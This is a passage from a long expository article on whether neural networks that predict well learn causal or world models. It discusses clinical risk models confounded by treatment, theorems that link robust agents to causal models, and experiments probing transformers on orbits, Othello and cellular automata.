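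The new model again gave asthmatics a lower risk. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete the model's curve for asthma or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Deciding how far to raise it is harder. In world A, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatics roughly the 12 per cent risk of other patients, when their risk at home is 30 per cent. No record contains the 30 per cent figure, so the expert has to supply it. A readable model lets people notice where it conflicts with their own causal knowledge, but it doesn't give them that knowledge. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves causally.

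Whether the original rule is a mistake depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting deaths among its customers should keep it, because asthmatics will still get the care that lowers their risk. The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change that care.

The doctors' explanation is plausible, but no one tested it by sending asthmatics home. It also combines two causes. Home treatment would be very dangerous if asthmatics do well mainly because intensive care saves them, but less dangerous if they do well mainly because they arrive early with milder pneumonia.

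### Treatment effects in other risk models

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of these effects. The estimated odds of death were more than 30 per cent lower with a history of chest pain, 20 per cent lower with asthma and 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease. For an asthmatic whose risk would otherwise be 10.9 per cent, that means a risk of about 8.9 per cent. These figures do not independently confirm the earlier finding, because they come from the 1990s project's data, collected in 1987 and 1988. All the patients were hospital inpatients, so the data contain no outcomes for home treatment, the option the project wanted to assess.

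Newer evidence comes from intensive-care records that one hospital collected over three decades. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet the estimated risk of death fell once sodium passed 150 milliequivalents per litre, and it was lower for patients above 155 than for patients at 145. Similarly, in the latest records, risk was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble.

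These records also include treatments, which makes the explanation more convincing than in the asthma case. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at about the sodium level where risk began to fall, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 milligrams per decilitre. Lengerich and colleagues reason that a patient's untreated risk should change smoothly, so a sudden change at a round number probably reflects a treatment rule. This reasoning relies on a causal assumption about the body. They add that only prospective studies could establish the causal links definitively.

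van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, examine how developers of clinical models handle the treatments that patients in their data have already had. One approach is to ignore them, which produces what they call risk "under current care". The pneumonia models did this. So did QRISK3, which British doctors use to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. A person may have a low score because similar people started taking statins later on, and so may not have a low risk without them.

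Including the treatment as an input can also mislead. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years and has an input for blood-pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with a particular set of test results, the estimate is 15 per cent. Changing only the medication input to "no" reduces it to 11 per cent. This is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication, because people who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and is not among the model's inputs.

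Some developers avoid using treatment as an input by training only on people who received it, or only on people who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that if PREDICT's developers had used only people without the medication, the woman's estimate would again have been about 11 per cent, because it would have come from healthier people.

Controlling for more variables can also distort an estimate of cause and effect. A model based on the records of more than 17 million British adults associated smoking with a lower risk of death from COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model controlled for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and so left part of smoking's harm out of the estimate. Its developers warned against interpreting the association as causal, but France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

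Using a model can also make its predictions out of date. If doctors change their treatments in response to the scores, patients no longer receive the care that the scores were based on.

### What can supply the missing knowledge

The difficulty in these cases would be the same for a table of percentages or a human reader with the same records, so the cases do not clearly support the view of Holmberg and colleagues that a network built from associations cannot answer "What if I do?" The cause could lie in the data or in neural networks themselves, and a mathematical result distinguishes the two possibilities.

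In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study structural causal models in which a small neural network computes each variable from its causes. They prove that for any structural causal model, some model of this kind gives the same answers about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But training such a model to reproduce the observational data almost never determines its answers about interventions, because other networks reproduce the same data and give different answers.

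Randomised data can remove the ambiguity. If a hospital assigns care by lottery, then

P(death | asthma, home) = P(death | asthma, do(home))

and an ordinary classifier that has care among its inputs will learn the effect of sending asthmatics home. It needs no new architecture or loss. van Geloven and colleagues say that randomised trials are the only setting where purely predictive methods may be enough for this. They also note that trials are often small, exclude many kinds of patient, and become harder to interpret when people stop taking their treatment.

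Without a trial, records of treatments can be enough if they come with the right assumptions. In the drug example, suppose we know that high blood pressure is the only thing linking doctors' prescriptions to patients' chances. We can then look at drug-takers with and without high blood pressure separately and weight the two groups by their share of all patients:

P(survive | do(drug)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25

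Every number on the right comes from the records, and the result is correct. But the same calculation would still give 0.25 if the drug did nothing, as in the rewritten model, where the correct answer is 0.44. The records cannot justify the assumption about blood pressure, which has to rest on knowledge of how doctors prescribe and how the disease works.

Researchers often state such assumptions as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that checks whether a diagram and the data together are enough to determine a given causal effect. If they are, the algorithm trains a neural model to estimate the effect.

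Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes another method, double machine learning. In its simplest form it assumes that

y = θT + g(X) + E

where y is the outcome, T the treatment, X the patient's other relevant features and E noise. One network predicts T from X, and another predicts y from X. Researchers subtract each prediction from the actual value and measure how the remainder of y varies with the remainder of T. This gives θ, the effect of the treatment, provided that X includes everything that influences both. Both networks are ordinary predictors, and the causal knowledge is in the choice of X and in how researchers combine the results.

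Programs can also try to learn the diagram from data, but Buijsman reports mixed results. One neural network method found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse arrow in 35. It included one false arrow in 95 runs.

Buijsman doubts that researchers can get correct causal explanations directly from a standard predictor. Methods based on causal abstraction can extract a structural causal model from a network, but a model extracted from the pneumonia predictor would still show asthma lowering the risk of death. It would describe the network correctly but could be badly wrong about untreated patients. Buijsman attributes the error to intensive care as a confounder, a common cause of two variables. That seems slightly off, because asthma leads to the intensive care. In world A, asthma does reduce deaths as long as the hospital keeps its policy. The extracted model would fail to predict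 what happens if the policy changes.

Some recent networks learn from simulations to answer questions about interventions. *Do-PFN* (2025) trains a network on many artificial data sets from random structural causal models, with the results of simulated interventions as the correct answers. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to all three levels. Its transformer reads a table of observational data and assigns probabilities to ranges of the outcome, so it is a classifier in form.

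They tested the method on simulated systems with kinds of equations that were absent from its training data. Its mean squared error for interventions was 0.765, against 0.885 for the best of the other methods. Giving it the true causal diagram reduced this to 0.739, and reduced the error on counterfactuals from 0.607 to 0.572. The diagram barely changed the error on ordinary predictions (0.537 without it and 0.538 with it), as one would expect if it supplies information that ordinary prediction doesn't need. On two data sets based on real sales and law-school admissions, the counterfactual answers came from an accepted causal diagram, so those tests depend on that diagram being right.

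This does not contradict the theorem, because the designers' assumptions enter through the systems they choose to simulate. Suppose they include systems like worlds A and B, and the network then reads the hospital's records. The records are equally probable in both worlds, so they give no reason to favour either. The best possible estimate of the death rate for asthmatics sent home is

w × 0.30 + (1 − w) × 0.10

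where w is the share of world A among the simulated systems of these two kinds. If the designers simulated both equally often, the network should answer 20 per cent, and a million more records from the same hospital would not change that.

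## When success at a task requires causal knowledge

The doctors in the invented hospital don't need to know whether they are in world A or world B as long as every asthmatic gets intensive care, but they do once that policy changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) generalize this by proving that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

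### Regret and shifts

An agent here is anything that chooses a decision on the basis of its inputs. A classifier counts, with the label as its decision. A utility function U scores each decision, and regret is the gap between the best possible average score and the agent's own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Suppose a classifier scores one point for each correct label and averages 0.90. If the best possible classifier with the same inputs averages 0.95, the first classifier has a regret of 0.05. Noise that no classifier could overcome does not increase regret.

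The shifts are interventions on the data-generating process. A shift can fix a variable at one value, or change it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as moving every object in an image to the left. It can also apply different changes to randomly chosen shares of the cases. Richens and Everitt tell the agent which shift has happened. This makes the task easier, so an agent that had to discover the shift itself would need at least as much knowledge.

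The theorem has several other conditions. The decision must not affect the things that determine its score. This is true of most classification, but not of a hospital whose predictions change patients' care. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this condition. The task must also have no single policy that is best under every distribution. Finally, the agent has to cope with shifts in every variable of the environment, including those it never observes.

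Under these conditions, if the agent's regret is zero, someone who knows only the variables, the utility function and the agent's decisions can work out the causal diagram and all its probabilities. This result covers every variable that influences the utility, for almost all environments. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model can calculate low-regret decisions for any such shift. These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because good decisions under interventions contain information that observational data lack.

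### Two diseases and a painkiller

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly, and a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each disease affects half of all patients. Of the patients with one disease, 80 per cent also have the other, compared with 20 per cent of patients without the first. These figures are equally consistent with X causing Y and with Y causing X.

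The painkiller is worth 5 points to a patient with either disease or both. It costs 1 point in side effects for a patient with neither. The doctor has to make one decision for a whole ward, where a share q of the patients have been cured of X only and the rest of both diseases. Let p be P(Y | do(no X)), the proportion of patients who have Y after a cure for X. A share pq of the ward then has Y, and the average gain from giving everyone the painkiller is

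5pq − (1 − pq) = 6pq − 1

The best decision switches from "don't treat" to "treat" at q = 1/(6p). An observer who sees a perfect doctor's decisions on many wards can find the switching point and solve for p.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Y before any cure | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with Y after a cure for X | 20% | 50% |
| Value of q where the best decision switches | 0.83 | 0.33 |

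Curing X reduces Y only if X causes Y, so we can infer the direction of causation from the switching point. The doctor needs to know that direction because, on a ward with q = 0.5, the painkiller gains 0.5 points per patient if Y causes X but loses 0.4 if X causes Y.

An observer learns less from the decisions of a less careful doctor. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1 points, the observer's estimate of p lies between 0.18 and 0.22 in one world and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the other, so the observer can still tell which disease causes the other. If the limit is 0.5, the doctor can follow the same rule in both worlds, treating whenever q is above 0.5, and the observer can't tell the direction of causation from the decisions on these wards.

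The example also shows why the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. The painkiller is worth exactly 5 points to everyone with X, whether or not they have Y, so a perfect doctor never needs to know how often X leads to Y, and no observer could recover that number. An observer could recover it if the painkiller were worth 6 points to patients with both diseases.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. They identified the correct causal direction about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even when the agent's regret could be as large as 30 per cent of the difference in utility between its two options.

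### A classifier on one distribution

The theorem covers classification tasks, but a classifier trained and used on one distribution does not meet the theorem's main condition, because it only has to make good decisions when the distribution does not shift. The hospital's classifier could have zero regret in both world A and world B, so its success there does not show whether it has causal knowledge.

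The theorem does limit what such training can achieve. In another of Richens and Everitt's examples, a classifier predicts a label from features that the label causes, such as a disease from its symptoms. Enough training data will show how often each combination of disease and symptoms occurs. But the classifier must distinguish cause from effect if it has to handle changes both in how common the disease is and in the symptoms themselves. For example, a new drug that suppresses fever reduces the number of patients with a fever but not the number with the disease. One distribution doesn't generally determine the causal direction, so no training method can guarantee this robustness from that data alone. Further assumptions or unlabelled data from the new setting could help.

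Arguably, few classifiers are trained and used on only one distribution. Engineers often combine data from many hospitals or websites, and a network that does well across all of them has passed a harder test. Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that agents that can handle a smaller set of shifts have learned part of the causal model. How much success shows about causal knowledge depends on which shifts the network handles. Pizzochero and Ratti's tumour network performed well with a second hospital's staining, but a network could do that by relying less on colour, without modelling anything about how tumours develop.

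### Agents with many goals

A companion result keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. The agent sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal,

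P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best policy)

What an observer can recover is P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and half that for goals of 401.

The proof again uses choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.35, after which the door closes again. The robot succeeds if it steps left and then opens the door at most k times in 20 pushes, or if it steps right and then opens it more than k times. The robot can't change the odds later, so the best first step shows which result is more probable. That step is to the right for every k up to 6 and to the left from 7 onwards, and 7/20 matches the door's 0.35 probability of opening.

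Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that take only one step without having learned any of the transition probabilities. Its choices would be just as good if all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were. A classifier that labels each input separately is closer to this agent than to the robot.

The many-goals result also requires less causal knowledge than the theorem about shifts. A robot that knows how often its heater leaves a room both warm and dry can plan with that knowledge without knowing whether the warmth causes the dryness. If someone installed a dehumidifier, the robot would need to know whether it does.

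*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options can succeed half as often as the best policy while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. An observer can ask the agent to choose between r openings in a row and s failures in a row, and compare its choices across many values of r and s. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

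Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partial observation, where it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This works because the goals refer to the true states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first step, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may reach a goal without noticing. It only needs to know the odds when it makes its first choice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. We can therefore conclude little from this version about agents that must learn about hidden causes from what they observe.

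### Do real systems meet the bound?

Strictly, the answer is probably no. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an imperfect, deterministic agent acts only on its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is some long goal at which the agent fails more often than that. A bound could still hold for goals of limited length, but the experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that even this is demanding. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every goal length tested, every agent failed completely at some goals.

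The same experiments provide the best evidence that the theorem still matters. The agents did well on average, and a simplified version of the recovery method still estimated the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate given in the theorem. The worst-case condition may be much stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

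Lu and colleagues instead look for the parts of an environment that an agent knows well. They test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent passes, the error in the recovered probability is the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/n and a term proportional to the failure rate. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed the test, and it took a nearly optimal route to collect the key and open the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops.

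This is more realistic than a single guarantee for the whole environment, but it is an audit and can't discover an unknown causal fact. It requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate, and a transition passes only if that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish an agent with false beliefs from one that plans badly.

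### Recoverable from behaviour, or stored inside?

Suppose a clinic gives its staff a card that reads "treat if more than five-sixths of the ward were cured of X only". An observer who knows the payoffs can calculate from this rule that 20 per cent of patients have Y after a cure for X. But that figure is not on the card, and the staff do not need it. Whoever wrote the card may have had a causal model or found the rule by trial and error.

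Richens and Everitt claim that low-regret decisions under shifts are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and the card fits that description. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their own result shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but doesn't show whether the agent uses one to plan or what the agent knows.

The theorem requires good decisions for infinitely many mixtures of shifts, and a finite network can't store a separate answer for each. It needs a compact way to produce them, and something like a causal model is a natural candidate. However, the proofs don't establish that the network uses such a model, because they apply to any mechanism that gives the right answers.

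More direct evidence comes from agents that have to remember what they have learned. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, 2026) study an agent that does not know which version of an environment it is in. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. In their test environment, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and one down. In one version the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one of them.

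A network without memory reached the correct end of the fork in 19 per cent of runs, worse than the 50 per cent it could have achieved by always committing to an arm. Networks with some form of memory reached it in 75 to 88 per cent. Yamin and colleagues trained linear probes to read the version from each network's activations at the fork. On the first visit, the probes did no better than chance. After the agent entered an arm and came back, they were correct at least 97 per cent of the time for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for the one without.

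They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from the memory and the chosen action. For one recurrent network, which updates its memory at each step, the decoder was wrong at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome. So the memory contained information about the actions' effects.

This goes further than recovering a model from behaviour, since the information is inside the network. In Yamin and colleagues' set-up, the past can affect the agent's actions only through its memory, so an agent that reliably turns the right way after a failed attempt must be using something stored there. But that may not be the particular pattern that the probe reads. An activation intervention that changed the remembered version and reversed the agent's turn would be stronger evidence that it is.

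Richens and colleagues think such interventions risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently when researchers alter its model of the world must already have a causal model. The Othello experiments avoid this problem because the researchers measured whether the response was consistent instead of assuming it.

### Learning from recorded experiments

Neither theorem explains how an agent could acquire causal knowledge from a fixed data set. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe one way in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The data a model passively receives can include the results of other people's interventions. In their example, the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

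A transformer-based agent was trained to imitate an expert in simulated systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links differed between episodes. In each episode, the expert first intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned by raising the probability of the expert's recorded actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. It took no actions of its own during training.

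In the training systems, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The agent still ran the experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched strategies based on correlations or simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen the expert test.

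The agent had learned a procedure for finding causes. Its weights could not have contained the link from D to E in advance, so it had to learn this anew in each system. Follow-up tests confirmed that it needed to intervene in the system to do so, rather than only observe it.

Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to find out which feature earned a reward. It learned more readily when it also had to predict explanations such as "correct, the latent feature is shape". In another task, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in all three features, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. Explanations supplied this causal information. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture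 chose by texture.

Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the experimental task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features earned the reward. The model could then handle cases where the third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

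These systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that it removes the problem of confounding. A model that had learned their procedure might propose choosing at random which asthmatics to send home, but it could not distinguish world A from world B until the hospital ran that experiment.

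## Accurate forecasts without the law behind them

The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned from records of experiments, but nobody could experiment on the planets. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out from observations that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and this was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

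F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Newton's law and a rule that simply continues a planet's past orbit predict the same positions for an undisturbed planet. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would leave and never return, while the rule would keep it on its circle. Records of ordinary orbits contain no such event, so a network could forecast them perfectly with either the law or the rule.

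Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. For an orbit, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The state determines both the next position and the force, so a network that has learned to infer the state should need little extra training to answer a new question about the system. Task-specific rules could forecast positions equally well but help little with other tasks.

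*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines learning a world model by the network's internal computation, which must pass through a representation of the process that generates the data. It excludes cases where such a representation follows trivially from the data or the task. Vafa and colleagues instead look at how a network behaves when it learns something new.

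### Orbits without forces

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either every week or every six months. They ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. The transformer was therefore a classifier, with the bins as its categories.

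On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a small new data set. They gave it 1 per cent of the true force vectors for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, including

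F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five equations do not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple program given the true states as input.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, since all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits its predictions. Either way, the network had not learned to predict forces that follow an inverse-square law.

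A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so little about m₁ can be inferred from the positions, and the test might therefore seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion depends noticeably on the other's mass. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

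### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. Researchers fine-tune the network on many small data sets in which the label depends only on the state, and compare its predictions for new inputs. Unlike the probes in the Othello studies, this one does not read activations.

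A simple case is a walker on a line of numbered positions, starting at position 1. The histories "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. For each data set, researchers toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on some labelled histories. They then measure two things:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = P(different predictions | different states)

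Three invented models would give roughly these results over ten data sets:

| Model | Same label for "right" and "right, stay" | Different labels for "right" and "right, right" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the position | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gives every history the same label | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Guesses at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Two coin tosses agree half the time, so the ideal score in the last column is 5 of 10. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model with 8 of 10 and 4 of 10 would then score 0.6 for respecting state and 0.8 for distinguishing it. A model needs high scores on both, because one that always gives the same output scores perfectly on the first measure and one that gives random outputs scores perfectly on the second.

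For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the state, and the network was compared with a program that had access to the state. After fine-tuning on 100 such data sets, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Lattice and Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the two measures to Othello and to walks on a line, which they call a lattice. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. On a line with five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, and in Othello the transformer's was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The table compares the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

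| Task | Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Lattice | Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Lattice | LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello | Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Transformer, trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Scores on the lattice were high when there were few positions and fell as the number rose. This may be because every move is legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network can predict legal moves just by detecting whether the walker is at an end. The recurrent networks may have done better here because they have to carry a count forward, whereas a transformer can check the whole history again at each step.

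Vafa and colleagues tested a similar idea by separating pairs of different states that share the same legal moves from pairs that don't. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. All five networks showed this gap on both tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

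Despite the apparent conflict, this can be compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT contains an accurate board and uses it to choose moves, because a network can use information for one task without relying on it when it learns another. The coin-toss test is also harsh because it assigns unrelated labels to two boards that differ by a single disc. A network that represented every square correctly might well treat such boards alike, which would lower its score for distinguishing states.

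More natural tasks gave a better result. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer reached 95.6 per cent accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75.4 per cent if it had not. Learning to predict moves had therefore given it something reusable about the board, even though its scores on the inductive bias probe had not improved. Across networks, scores on the probe correlated positively with results on three such tasks, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97.

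### Three design choices

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing force to three choices in the design of the orbit network. One was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. The loss doesn't directly teach the network which bins are close together, because it doesn't depend on how far a wrong guess is from the correct bin, just as a language model's loss doesn't depend on what words mean.

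The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates linearly from the published network's bin vectors, they got an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distance on which the force depends.

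In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to use fewer bins or to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues tried predicting positions as ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. When a network forecasts many steps ahead, it takes its own predictions as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by pulling each prediction back to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to correct errors.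 With the right amount of noise, predicting numbers worked better than predicting bins at every data set size they tried.

With these two changes, the network made good forecasts but still did not represent force precisely. It did so only after Liu and colleagues shortened its context, the number of past positions it can see, from 100 to 2.

A short calculation shows why this works. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

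next = 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

In the data, Δt is 0.2 and the acceleration is 1/r² towards the sun. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in one time step. If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.02, 0.20). It actually reaches (0.98, 0.20), which is 0.04 closer to the sun. This difference equals the acceleration, which is 1 here, times Δt². A network given only two positions has to supply this correction, which is proportional to the force.

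A network given 100 positions can instead work out the ellipse, which a few points are enough to determine, and continue the curve. Linear probes suggest that each network used the method that suited the number of positions it was given. In the network given 2 positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. In the network given 100, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9.

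### What the remedies assume

Transformers can therefore represent gravitational force, and their failure in the orbit experiment was not inherent. Vafa had not claimed it was. He said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the study tested whether models had so far progressed from prediction to world models, not whether they could.

But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for. The later conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* emphasises that the assumptions built into the network need not contain much knowledge of the law. This is fair for the assumptions about space and noise, which would suit many physical systems. The choice of a two-position context is much more specific, because it relies on the fact that Newton's law determines acceleration, so position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next. Someone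 who didn't know this and chose the context by forecasting accuracy would have picked the long one, which gave smaller errors. They also wouldn't have known to probe the network for force.

The remedy also depends on a simplification. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, whereas the stars in the original experiment varied tenfold in mass. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its star, so with varied stars even a perfect network would need at least three positions. The short-context network also could not learn how force depends on the sun's mass from data in which that mass never changed, so it could not predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

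Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would predict much better in situations unlike its training data. One could test this by giving a planet a push halfway through its orbit. A network that is given two positions should predict accurately again once both come from after the push, while one that is given 100 would keep fitting an ellipse to positions from two different orbits.

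In an essay on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Ziming Liu argues that the ellipse-fitting network also has a world model, but a different one. People catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and many internal models may serve a network equally well if it has only one task. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses doesn't help predict chaotic motion. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that transformers trained on several tasks about the same artificial world represented that world more consistently than transformers trained on one task. This remedy requires less knowledge of the law, but someone still has to choose tasks for which the law matters.

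Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, show how well a network can forecast with more general assumptions. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells, and in their version each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and the number of black cells around it. There are 262,144 such rules. A network received eight frames produced by a rule absent from its training data and had to forecast the next eight. A standard convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly but got only 18.9 per cent of forecasts entirely right.

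A network that processes each pair of adjacent frames together got 99.7 per cent of the forecasts right. Its designers had to know that each frame depends only on the one before and on neighbouring cells, but they did not build in the specific rule. Without this built-in structure, one standard transformer reached 85.6 per cent, and two larger ones reached 37.3 and 52.7 per cent. Guo and Liu conclude that built-in structure makes a network more reliable rather than more capable.

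### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the original result. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network without changing its weights. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at 0.05.

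They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a good objection to the test on our own solar system, but it applies less well to the symbolic regression, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of different masses there.

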